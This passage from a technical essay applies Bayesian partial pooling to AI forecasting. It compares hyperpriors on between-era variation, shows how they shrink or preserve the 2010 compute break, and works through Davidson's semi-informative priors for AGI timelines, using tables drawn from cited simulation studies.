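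Röver and colleagues compare the families by scaling each so that its median for τ is 1. The half-normal then needs a scale of 1.48, the exponential a mean of 1.44 and the half-Cauchy a scale of 1. The tails still differ, with a 5% prior chance that τ exceeds 2.9 under the half-normal, 4.3 under the exponential and 12.7 under the half-Cauchy. If the average doubling time were 12 months, the implied 95% range for an unseen era's doubling time would run from about two weeks to 25 years under the half-normal, and from about 20 minutes to 24,000 years under the half-Cauchy.

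Gelman has come to prefer priors with thinner tails. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, a 2018 post on his blog, he says he moved from uniform priors and inverse-gamma priors, which he considers worse, to the half-Cauchy and other half-t priors, and now favours a half-normal with scale 1.

A scale of 1 means different things in different units. For era doubling times in natural logs, the unit half-normal gives a 95% chance that a typical era is within a factor of 7 of the average. For the same data in base-10 logs, which many charts of AI compute use, that factor would be 91, and in base-2 logs it would be 3.9.

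### What the simulations found

Brehm, Wagner and colleagues (2021) tested inverse-gamma and half-t priors on simulated data, where the true τ is known, in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*. One of their three models copies the eight schools, with the original standard errors and an average effect fixed at zero. They generated 100 datasets for each of three true values of τ and fitted every dataset under 14 priors, seven from each family. The table gives the average estimate of τ for the four priors from earlier literature, followed by the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

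| Prior | True τ = 0.4 | True τ = 2 | True τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on τ² | 1.6 (0%) | 1.6 (100%) | 2.4 (20%) |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 2.5 (100%) | 2.7 (100%) | 5.2 (88%) |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 1.0 (100%) | 1.0 (100%) | 1.1 (5%) |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1.2 times the true τ | 1.1 (100%) | 3.1 (100%) | 8.6 (100%) |

The third row is the most useful for a forecaster with few eras. The true τ rose 25-fold, but the average estimate only went from 0.99 to 1.14, because the prior's mean is 1 and the data barely moved the estimate away from it, even with eight groups and a known average. The half-Cauchy looks far better, but Brehm and colleagues set its scale from the true value of τ, which a real analyst wouldn't know.

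Brehm and colleagues tested inverse-gamma and half-t priors whose scales were wrong by a factor of 1.5, with four degrees of freedom in both. When the true τ was 10 and the scale was too large, the average estimate was 14.3 with the inverse-gamma prior and 9.1 with the half-t prior. When the scale was too small, the estimates were 8.1 and 6.6. Overall, half-t priors were usually less biased, while inverse-gamma priors had similar coverage and shorter intervals. The researchers advise thinking about the likely size of τ before setting the parameters of either prior. For AI eras, the uncertainty about τ is much larger than a factor of 1.5.

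Fuglstad and colleagues simulated data with as few as five groups and 10 or 50 observations per group, generating 500 datasets per scenario. Differences between groups accounted for between 10% and 90% of a total variance of 1. The researchers compared four joint priors of their own with an inverse-gamma prior, an exponential prior and a half-Cauchy with scale 25. Their joint priors apply to the total variance and to the share of it that lies between groups, so an analyst can think about that share directly.

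With five groups, the half-Cauchy was the least computationally stable of the seven priors. Fuglstad and colleagues counted a fit as unstable when more than 0.1% of the sampler's steps were divergent, meaning that its numerical approximation broke down. An unstable fit may have missed part of the posterior, but the number of unstable fits doesn't measure how accurate the stable ones were. The researchers discarded every five-group dataset that caused trouble for any prior, and note that this may have biased the comparison slightly. With 10 and 50 groups, the half-Cauchy was stable, and their preferred joint prior was at least as good in bias and coverage.

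The scale probably explains some of the trouble. The true standard deviation between groups in these simulations was between 0.32 and 0.95, so a scale of 25 was at least 26 times the true value. Gelman chose 25 for his SAT example as a considered judgement about test scores. As a default for other data, it is close to a uniform prior.

### Is the half-Cauchy a safe default for eras?

The usual argument for it is that its flat top barely favors some small values over others, while its heavy tail lets the data override the prior's scale if the two conflict. With only two eras, however, the data provide almost no information about the upper tail. For each of several hyperpriors, the table gives the posterior median of τ for the compute eras and the value that τ has a 5% posterior chance of exceeding. All of them use a flat prior on the eras' average, μ.

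| Hyperprior on τ | Prior: 5% chance above | Two eras: median | Two eras: 5% chance above | Three eras: median | Three eras: 5% chance above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 1.1 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Half-normal, scale 1.48 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.87 | 2.1 |
| Exponential, mean 1.44 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
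| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 13 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 25 | 320 | 4.7 | 40 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Uniform | none | none | none | 1.4 | 15 |

The three priors with a median of 1 (half-normal 1.48, exponential 1.44 and half-Cauchy 1) give almost the same posterior median, about 1.1 to 1.2 with two eras. The choice of family mainly affects the upper end of the posterior, which ranges from 2.7 to 4.3. Changing the scale of the half-Cauchy has a much larger effect. Röver and colleagues similarly report from experience that small differences between similar densities matter little, and that the range of τ where the prior puts most of its probability matters most.

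Under the unit half-normal prior, τ has a 5% chance of exceeding 2.0 both before and after seeing two eras, so the upper end of the posterior matches the prior's. If a forecaster accepts the third era, the 5% threshold falls to 1.7.

For these eras, a half-Cauchy scale that is too large distorts the estimate of τ more than one that is too small. As the scale grows, the half-Cauchy approaches the uniform prior, which gives an improper posterior with two eras, so the posterior median of τ keeps rising. A scale of 0.1 does little harm because the gap between the first two eras is clear and the prior's heavy tail lets the likelihood override it. When the gap is less clear, a small scale can distort the estimate too. With only the deep-learning and large-scale trends, cutting the scale from 1 to 0.1 lowers the posterior median from 0.55 to 0.14.

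## When does pooling erase a deep-learning break, and when does it exaggerate one?

Pooling shrinks the estimated break between two eras by moving their estimated rates towards each other. How far it moves them depends on τ, which two eras barely determine. A forecaster can therefore pool too much and erase a real break, or pool too little and exaggerate the break by taking a noisy gap at face value when eras typically differ little.

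### The right amount of shrinkage

If a forecaster knew τ, the best estimate of the true log gap between two eras would follow from the same precision weighting as before. The true gap has variance 2τ² and the measurement error adds S², so

estimated gap = d · 2τ² / (S² + 2τ²)

When the two eras have the same standard error s, the fraction is the pooling weight w. If τ and s are both 0.5, the best estimate is half the observed log gap. An observed gap of 1, meaning one era was 2.7 times as fast as the other, then becomes 0.5, or 1.65 times as fast.

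Treating the eras as identical has an expected squared error of 2τ², because the forecaster misses the whole true gap. Taking the observed gap at face value has an expected squared error of S². The two are equal when τ = S/√2, which is 0.5 in this example. Both errors are then 0.5, twice the 0.25 that the best estimate achieves. Treating the eras as identical has the smaller expected error when τ is below 0.5, and taking the gap at face value does when τ is above 0.5, but the forecaster doesn't know τ.

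### The same two eras under seven hyperpriors

Suppose that two eras have log rates of 0 and 1, each with a standard error of 0.5, and that the forecaster puts a flat prior on their average, μ. Then d = 1 and S² = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Putting these into the marginal likelihood gives

L(τ) ∝ (0.5 + 2τ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−1 / (2(0.5 + 2τ²)))

The likelihood peaks at τ = 0.5, where 0.5 + 2τ² = 1, and is still 86% of that maximum at τ = 0. The next table gives the relative likelihood for several values of τ, and the break a forecaster would report if they were certain of that value.

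| τ | Likelihood, relative to its peak | Share of the log gap kept | Implied break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 0% | none |
| 0.2 | 91% | 14% | 1.15 times |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 1.65 times |
| 1 | 85% | 80% | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 53% | 94% | 2.6 times |
| 5 | 23% | 99% | 2.7 times |

Every value of τ from 0 to 1 has a likelihood within 15% of the best value's, yet the implied break ranges from none to a factor of 2.2. The choice among these values therefore depends mostly on the prior.

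To get the posterior mean of the gap, the forecaster averages the share kept over the posterior distribution of τ. Röver and Friede (2020), in *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, derive this rule for meta-analysis, where the weight of each study in a full Bayesian analysis is the posterior average of its weight at each τ. Applied to the two eras, it gives the following results for seven hyperpriors:

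| Hyperprior | Posterior chance that τ < 0.2 | Posterior chance that τ > 1 | Posterior mean of the log gap | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.1 | 71% | 4% | 0.15 | 1.2 times |
| Inverse-gamma(0.000001, 0.000001) on τ² | 63% | 15% | 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 35% | 26% | 0.44 | 1.55 times |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 16% | 25% | 0.53 | 1.7 times |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 16% | 32% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
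| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on τ² | 0% | 52% | 0.79 | 2.2 times |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 10 | 5% | 73% | 0.82 | 2.3 times |

The same data therefore give a break of about 1.2 or 2.3 times. Röver and colleagues interpret such priors by calculating how much two randomly chosen groups would differ at a given τ. When effects are measured on a log scale, the median difference corresponds to a factor of 1.10 at τ = 0.1, 1.21 at τ = 0.2, 1.61 at τ = 0.5 and 2.60 at τ = 1.

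The half-Cauchy prior with scale 0.1 puts half its probability below τ = 0.1, where most pairs of eras would differ by less than about 10%. A forecaster who uses this prior will attribute most of a measured 2.7-fold gap to error, because this likelihood is too flat to outweigh the prior.

The two inverse-gamma priors with small parameters have a similar effect for a different reason. Above a soft cut-off near √ε, they give every tenfold range of τ about the same probability. When ε = 0.000001, the cut-off is about 0.001, and there are a little more than two tenfold ranges between it and 0.2. When ε = 0.001, there is less than one tenfold range between the cut-off and 0.2, so this prior pools the eras less.

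The half-normal and half-Cauchy priors with scale 1 are nearly flat up to τ = 0.5, so the posterior follows the likelihood in that range. Their different upper tails change the estimated gap by only 0.03, because the share kept is already close to its ceiling at large τ. Both estimates are near the 0.5 that a forecaster who knew τ = 0.5 would report. That agreement depends on the numbers in this example and doesn't show that a scale of 1 is correct.

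The inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior gives τ less than a 2% chance of being below 0.5 and almost none of being below 0.3, so it nearly rules out the range in which pooling would be strong. Gelman found that the same prior pooled too much in his eight-schools example. The effects differ because a τ of about 1 is large for the log of a growth rate but tiny for SAT points.

The half-Cauchy prior with scale 10 is nearly flat where the likelihood is high. The posterior therefore has a similar slowly declining upper tail to the likelihood, with 73% of its probability above τ = 1. Half of the prior's probability lies above τ = 10, where most pairs of eras would differ more than 10,000-fold. Nobody believes AI eras differ that much, but the prior seems harmless to a forecaster who thinks of it only as "wide".

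Röver and Friede prove that shifting the prior towards larger τ always shifts the posterior the same way, which means less pooling. Raising the half-Cauchy scale can therefore only increase the estimated break, so the three half-Cauchy rows would come out in this order whatever the data.

When the question is whether deep learning changed the rate of progress at all, a large τ leads the forecaster to accept whatever gap the noise has produced. Röver and colleagues' view that overestimating τ is the more cautious mistake therefore doesn't apply to estimating a break.

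All seven estimates are also very uncertain. Even with τ fixed at 0.5, the 95% interval for the log gap runs from about −0.5 to 1.5, so the later era could have been anywhere from 0.6 to 4.4 times as fast as the earlier one.

### Why the less precisely measured era moves more

The two eras in the example move equally far because their standard errors are equal. In general, each era moves towards the other by

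shift of era j = d · s_j² / (S² + 2τ²)

When two eras are pooled, each era's estimate moves in proportion to its squared standard error, so an era whose standard error is twice as large moves four times as far. This follows from Röver and Friede's formula for the share that each of two studies keeps of its own estimate. The newest era, usually the one a forecaster cares about, tends to be the shortest and to have the fewest systems, so its estimate tends to move the most.

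Röver and Friede's example from medicine is similar. A randomised trial of doxycycline, an antibiotic, in the rare brain disorder Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease recruited 12 patients, and an observational study supplied 88 more. The log hazard ratios, which compare death rates with and without the drug, were −0.17 with a standard error of 0.63 in the trial and −0.50 with a standard error of 0.25 in the observational study. Under a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, the trial's estimate moves to −0.37, with 39.5% of the weight on the trial's own result. The observational estimate moves only about a sixth as far. Doubling the prior's scale raises the weight on the trial's own result to 53%.

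Röver and Friede also show that an estimate never keeps less than its weight under complete pooling, whatever the data and the prior. For the trial, that weight is 13.5%. For a given prior the minimum is higher, and the estimate reaches it when the two results are identical. With the scale of 0.5, the trial's minimum is 38.9%. Röver and Friede conclude that worries about a large body of outside data overwhelming a small study are largely unwarranted.

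That is less reassuring for eras, because the second floor is only as reliable as its prior. Röver and Friede base the scale of 0.5 on the usual variation between medical studies, and no comparable record exists for AI eras. They also advise against choosing a prior to get an acceptable weight.

An earlier paper by Röver and Friede, *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (2018), measures what happens when the prior is too narrow. It simulated pairs of studies 10,000 times for each combination of study sizes and true τ, and counted how often the pooled 95% interval for the first study contained that study's true effect. The table gives the results when the first study has 25 patients and the second has 400, and when the sizes are reversed.

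| Study of interest, and prior | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 patients, half-normal scale 0.5 | 99.7% | 93.4% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| 25 patients, half-normal scale 1 | 99.3% | 96.7% | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| 400 patients, half-normal scale 0.5 | 95.1% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 94.5% |

When τ is 2 and the prior has a scale of 0.5, the small study's intervals miss its true effect about four times as often as they should, because pooling pulls its estimate too far towards the large study's. The large study is almost unaffected. The small study also gets most of the benefit when the true effects are identical. Pooling then narrows its interval to 62% of the original width, which is equivalent to having 163% more patients, while the large study gains about 4%.

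Pooling also has less effect as the gap grows. Röver and Friede held a small study's estimate fixed and moved a larger study's estimate steadily away from it. At first the pooled estimate for the small study followed the larger study's estimate. As the gap widened, larger values of τ became more plausible, so pooling weakened and the small study's pooled estimate moved back towards its own data. Pooling therefore won't erase a wide enough break, provided that the prior gives some probability to a large τ.

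A forecaster who rejects the idea of a population of eras can use an alternative model from the same paper. Röver and Friede show that, with two estimates and a flat prior on μ, a model with no common average gives identical pooled estimates. One era is the reference, and the other equals the reference plus an offset with standard deviation √2·τ. The hyperprior then describes the typical size of a break, which may be easier to think about. But the offset is as likely to be a slowdown as a speed-up, which many forecasters would not accept for the arrival of deep learning.

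### Plugging in an estimate of zero

A forecaster who plugs in the best-fitting τ instead of using a hyperprior gets an estimated gap of d − S²/d when d is larger than S, and exactly zero otherwise. With the standard errors of the worked example, S is 0.71. If the observed log gap were 0.7 instead of 1, the later era would look twice as fast as the earlier one, but the estimated gap would be zero. A half-normal prior with scale 1 would keep about half of the observed gap, so the later era would be estimated to be 1.4 times as fast.

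The method also makes the forecaster too confident. Setting τ to zero gives both eras the same rate with a standard error of 0.35, smaller than the 0.5 either had on its own. Röver and Friede call complete pooling the least cautious analysis available. Gelman notes that classical and Bayesian analyses of hierarchical models differ most when the estimate of τ is near zero.

### The compute break of 2010

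The two-era compute data from Sevilla and colleagues are the opposite case, because their likelihood almost rules out τ = 0. At the best-fitting value, 0.92, the deep-learning era's own estimate gets 96% of the weight, and pooling moves its doubling time only from 5.7 to 5.9 months.

The forecaster doesn't have to trust the best value, because the break holds up across the whole posterior under very different hyperpriors:

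| Hyperprior | Share of the log gap kept | Break in growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 68% | 2.5 times |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 93% | 3.4 times |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.1 | 93% | 3.4 times |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 96% | 3.6 times |
| Inverse-gamma(0.000001, 0.000001) on τ² | 97% | 3.6 times |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 25 | 99% | 3.7 times |
| No pooling | 100% | 3.7 times |

The inverse-gamma prior that removed three quarters of the gap in the worked example removes about 3% here. Only the prior in the first row shrinks the gap substantially. It gives τ a 95% chance of being below 0.2, so a forecaster who adopts it has more or less assumed in advance that eras don't differ, and even then more than two thirds of the log gap remains.

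Complete pooling would give both eras a doubling time of about 13 months. The deep-learning era's estimate would change more because its standard error is larger, and the era's estimated growth would fall by more than half.

The break is even clearer in newer data. Using three times as many compute estimates as in 2022, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). That is a doubling time of 5.9 months, with a log standard error of about 0.05. The gap between this era and the pre-2010 era is almost nine times its standard error.

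Measurement error doesn't pose a serious risk of exaggeration here either. Taking the gap at face value beats complete pooling unless τ is below about 0.17, which would mean that a typical era grows within 18% of the average rate. But pooling doesn't correct errors that s leaves out, such as any part of the gap that comes from the choice of boundary.

### Which breaks are at risk

The ratio of the gap to its standard error, z = d/S, is a quick check. When z is above 1, the likelihood at τ = 0 relative to its peak is

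z · exp((1 − z²)/2)

With two eras, the likelihood that they don't differ at all (τ = 0) is 45% of the maximum likelihood when the estimated break is 2 standard errors (z = 2), 5.5% at z = 3 and 0.2% at z = 4. Below about z = 3, small values of τ fit the data well enough that the hyperprior can remove much of the break. Several comparisons of compute trends fall in that range.

| Comparison | Log gap | S | z | Likelihood at τ = 0, relative to its peak |
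|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 86% |
| Deep-learning and large-scale trends | 0.55 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Before 2010, and February 2022 to May 2024 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 2.4 | 24% |
| Record-setting systems, before and after 2009 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 15% |
| All milestone systems before 2010, regular-scale systems after | 1.32 | 0.23 | 5.6 | 0.0001% |

The third row shows how much less precise the estimate is for a short era. In addition to the long trend, Epoch AI fitted the period since February 2022 on its own. The central estimate was similar, at 4.4-fold growth a year, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 20 months, and the slow end is close to the pre-2010 doubling time of 21 months. The standard error on the log scale is about 0.55, roughly 12 times that of the full period since 2010.

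Suppose a forecaster treated that stretch as the start of the deep-learning era and had only the pre-2010 record to compare it with. That stretch alone gives a doubling time of 5.6 months. The pooled estimate would be 6.7 months if τ were 1, 9 months if τ were 0.5 and 15 months if τ were 0.2, so a forecaster with a tight hyperprior on τ would have detected little of a genuine break two years after it began.

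The fourth row shows the effect of having few systems. Sevilla and colleagues repeated their analysis with only record-setting systems, which used more compute than any system before them. The doubling time was 19.9 months for the 10 such systems up to 2009 and 7.2 months for the 7 from 2009 to 2016. The break is still large, at 2.8 times, but a half-Cauchy prior with scale 0.1 keeps only 47% of the log gap and gives an estimate of 1.6 times. A half-normal prior with scale 1 keeps 80% and gives 2.3 times. Sevilla and colleagues warn against relying on trends in record-setting systems, because outliers tend to dominate them. A small sample may not even give a usable rate. For 13 game-playing systems from 2009 to 2022, the lower end of their interval for growth was about zero, and the log of zero is undefined.

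Breaks are harder to estimate in measures of capability than in measures of compute, because capability measures often cover only a few years and analysts disagree about the shape of the trend as well as its slope. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so an era that starts there is only about two years old. The standard error from a single fitted curve, such as one of the four that fit METR's data equally well, leaves out the disagreement about shape. A forecaster who uses that standard error as s will make the gap look clearer than it is and pool too little.

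For a twofold break to reach z = 3, S must be no larger than 0.23. If the two eras are equally well measured, the forecaster must know each rate to within a factor of about 1.4 either way, at 95% confidence. Sevilla and colleagues' main estimate for the pre-deep-learning era, based on 19 systems spread over almost six decades, just about meets that standard.

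## What do years without AGI say about differences between eras?

Each era in the compute record has a measured growth rate and a standard error. Many forecasts instead concern the yearly chance of AGI, and AGI arrived in neither the era before 2010 nor the deep-learning era, so the best-fitting chance is zero for both. The log of zero is undefined, so there is no gap d to divide by S, and the formula that estimated τ from compute growth doesn't apply. A forecaster can still calculate how probable a record without AGI would be at each value of τ.

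### The likelihood of an AGI-free record

Let λ₁ be the hazard in the first era, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already, and let T₁ be the era's length in years. For small hazards, the probability that neither era produces AGI is

P(no AGI) = exp(−λ₁T₁ − λ₂T₂)

The probability of no AGI depends on the two hazards only through the sum λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂, so very different pairs of hazards can fit equally well. If the eras run from 1956 to 2010 and from 2010 to 2026, T₁ is 54 years and T₂ is 16. A hazard of 1/300 per year in both eras then gives the same probability as 1/500 before 2010 and about 1/128 afterwards, a nearly fourfold difference between the eras.

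Suppose that log hazards follow the two-level model, with a median hazard of 1/300 a year and standard deviation τ. Averaging the formula over the possible hazards gives the marginal likelihood of τ:

| τ | Typical distance of an era from the median | Probability of no AGI, 1956 to 2026 | Relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.79 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.77 | 98% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.72 | 91% |
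| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.58 | 74% |
| 5 | 150 times | 0.40 | 50% |

The likelihood ratio between τ = 0 and τ = 1 is only 1.1, whereas the compute record nearly ruled out τ = 0. As τ grows, the likelihood levels off at 0.25, about a third of its value at τ = 0. This happens because each era has an even chance of a hazard below the median, and in a very wide population most of those hazards are so low that 70 years without AGI would be almost certain. Since the likelihood does not fall toward zero, a uniform prior on τ gives no proper posterior.

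Even the slight evidence for τ = 0 depends on whether the forecaster holds the median or the mean hazard fixed as τ varies. Raising τ with the median fixed also raises the mean, which at τ = 1 is 1.65 times the median. If the forecaster instead fixes the mean at 1/300, the record of years without AGI has probability 0.81 at τ = 1, slightly more than at τ = 0. These years are evidence about the spread between eras only because they are evidence against high hazards.

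The compute calculations used a flat prior on the eras' average, μ, but that prior fails here. As μ, now the average log hazard, falls towards minus infinity, the probability of an AGI-free record approaches 1, so the area under the likelihood is infinite. The forecaster has to get a view of how hard AGI is from another source.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson tries to supply that view by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how much research and computing went into AI, and whether AGI has arrived. Davidson deliberately leaves out how AI systems work and what they can do.

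In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial that produces AGI with the same unknown probability p. Two numbers set the prior on p, which belongs to the beta family of distributions. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds that initial view. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

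E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 100 years without AGI lower the annual chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for the probability of something never yet observed, is the case N = 2 and v = 1. It implies that the researchers of 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Davidson rejects it for that reason and looks for a first-trial probability in the history of comparable projects:

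- For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, he suggests a lower bound of 1/3,000, a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He considers this group the most relevant.
- For technologies that transform work and society, he suggests an upper bound of 1/130, because there have been so few.
- Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year. The data are the best of any group, but he doubts that proving a theorem resembles building AGI.
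- Applying the same method to everything that scientists were trying to build in 2020 would predict too many breakthroughs unless the figure were below about 1/100.

He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and describes all the arguments as fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the framework, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300. Using 4% as the first-trial probability would give about a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

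### The start-time as all-or-nothing pooling

Davidson's framework uses a regime start-time instead of τ. Failure to build AGI before this date is supposed to reveal very little about the chances of building it afterwards, so the framework counts every later year in full and ignores the earlier ones. Moving the start-time from 1956 to 2010 therefore switches from complete pooling of the two eras to none, with no option for partial pooling.

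A later start-time gives the new era the same prior that the old one had, whereas an infinite τ in the two-level model would make each era's hazard completely uncertain, so the two aren't exactly equivalent. The choice of start-time changes only the correlation between the two hazards, which is 1 if the eras share a hazard and 0 if they are unrelated.

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next m years has a simple form:

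P(AGI within m years) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

This reproduces Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020. At his central value of 1/300, the chance is 4.2% if the count starts in 1956 and 4.8% if it starts in 2000. At 1/50 the chances are 12% and 19%, and under Laplace's rule they are 20% and 43%. At 1/1,000 both are 1.5%.

The next table applies the same formulas to a forecaster in 2026 who must decide whether to count all 70 years without AGI or only the 16 since 2010. The last column gives the probability of the AGI-free record if both eras share a single hazard, divided by its probability if each era has its own hazard, drawn independently from the same prior.

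| First-trial probability | Next year, 70 years count | Next year, 16 years count | Next ten years, 70 years count | Next ten years, 16 years count | Likelihood ratio for a shared hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.093% | 0.098% | 0.93% | 0.98% | 1.00 |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.32% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 1.01 |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 0.86% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 1.05 |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 1.5% | 7.8% | 13% | 1.15 |
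| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 5.6% | 12% | 37% | 13 |

With a prior of 1/300, discarding more than three quarters of the record raises next year's chance of AGI by only a sixth. With a prior of 1/50, the highest value Davidson thinks anyone could easily justify, it nearly doubles the chance, from 0.83% to 1.5%. At that prior, the record favours a shared hazard by a negligible 1.15 to 1, so a forecaster has to choose between the two estimates on other grounds.

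Laplace's rule is the exception. Under it, the record favours a shared hazard by 13 to 1. If each new era begins with a 50% chance of success in its first year, a long run of failures is unlikely, and two independent runs are much less likely. With a shared hazard, the first 54 failures make the next 16 likely. This evidence for pooling appears only under a prior that hardly anyone would defend for AGI.

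### Why a low first-trial probability hides the choice

The formula for E(p) adds two terms, N for the initial view and n/v for the failures. When N is 300, the forecaster starts out thinking AGI is about as hard as Laplace's rule would imply after 298 failed years, so whether another 54 failed years count makes little difference to E(p). Under Laplace's rule N is 2, so nearly all the scepticism comes from the failures.

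A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success gives a 95% prior chance that the yearly probability is below 1%. A forecaster with this prior would have expected seventy years without AGI, whatever the start-time. The small effect of the start-time therefore isn't evidence that the eras are alike or that τ is small.

The start-time matters more with fewer virtual successes, because each failure then changes the estimate more. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and half a virtual success, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range, the chance of AGI next year is 0.23% if all 70 years without AGI count and 0.30% if 16 do.

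The definition of a trial matters too. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, or each 1% increase in the compute behind the largest AI system. Both inputs have grown fast, so these definitions give more failed trials since 1956 and make the lack of AGI more surprising. With researcher-years, moving the start-time to 2000 raises his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%. With calendar years, the same move raises his high estimate from 9% to 12%.

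### Weighting years and rules

In one case, Davidson gives years partial weight instead of counting them fully or not at all. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, starting the count then would add almost 7,000 failures and cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%. He objects that technology moved much more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. Weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress shrinks the period before 1956 to 168, 220 or 139 trials respectively, and the forecast at 1/300 rises back to between 2.7% and 3.1%.

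This is a kind of partial pooling, with weights taken from economic history because they can't be estimated from the AI record. A forecaster could treat the years before 2010 the same way, counting each as half a trial. The chance of AGI next year would then be 0.29% with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 2.2% under Laplace's rule.

Davidson's overall forecast averages several update rules, each with its own first-trial probability, start-time and trial definition. The central version puts 30% on each of the three trial definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. Half of the 30% on compute goes to a rule with a late start-time. He then reweights the rules by the probability each gave to AGI not having arrived. For example, if first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, the lack of AGI by 2020 shifts the weights to 39% and 61%. The central version gives an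 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and the low and high versions give 1% and 18%. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

Using reweighting to learn the right start-time from the record favours late start-times for a doubtful reason. A rule that starts in 2010 makes no prediction about the previous 54 years, so it loses no weight for them. In one of Davidson's comparisons, a researcher-year rule that begins with half the weight drops to 38% if it starts in 1956, but only to 48% if it starts in 2000.

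The distortion can be large under Laplace's rule. Suppose a forecaster puts equal weight on start-times of 1956 and 2010. Scoring the 2010 rule only on the 16 years since then raises its weight to 81%. Scoring it on the earlier era too, with a separate hazard drawn from the same prior, lowers its weight to 7%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead, the two methods give weights of 54% and 50%.

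Leaving the early years out of the score is correct if AGI was practically impossible then. Davidson's case for a start-time of 2000 is close to that claim, since computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, at a price of up to $1 billion. But a forecaster who accepts this argument believes in advance that the later era has the higher hazard, and so can't treat the eras as exchangeable.

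## Does dividing history into more eras help?

If each era were measured perfectly, going from two eras to three would narrow the interval for τ a great deal, but nobody knows how many eras there have been. Analysts who revisited the record after 2022 reached different counts depending on which systems and measures they used.

### The compute eras after 2022

When Epoch AI updated the compute record in 2024, it also tested for breaks after 2010. For notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, it compared a single exponential trend with three alternatives: a trend whose growth rate changes at one date, a trend that can also jump at that date, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. It compared them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

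The single trend scored 1,352 and the trend with a change of rate scored 1,358. Epoch AI also resampled the data 1,000 times. The change of rate beat the single trend in 42% of the samples, and its best date ranged from November 2013 to October 2023. The data therefore provide little reason to draw a boundary, since it could lie almost anywhere in a decade.

The answer changes for frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those among the ten largest by compute at their release. A trend with a break outperformed a single trend in every resampled dataset. Growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems with unusually high compute, lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold. For the ten largest language models, the slowdown comes around mid-2020. Epoch AI suggests that developers before 2018 were catching up with the hardware already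 available, but it isn't confident in that explanation.

The years since 2010 contain one or two compute eras, depending on which systems are counted. If there are two, the second may begin in 2018 or 2020. Epoch AI's page on the long-run trend still gives a single growth rate for the whole period, 4.4-fold a year.

These choices don't change the estimate of τ much. The best-fitting value was 0.92 with one era before 2010 and one after, and 0.64 with the three eras defined in 2022. Frontier compute grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020 and 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Those periods overlap, but using them as the second and third eras gives a τ of about 0.85, with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 5. All three estimates lie in the flat part of the likelihood, so adding a third era has not narrowed the range of plausible values much.

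### The proposed break of 2024

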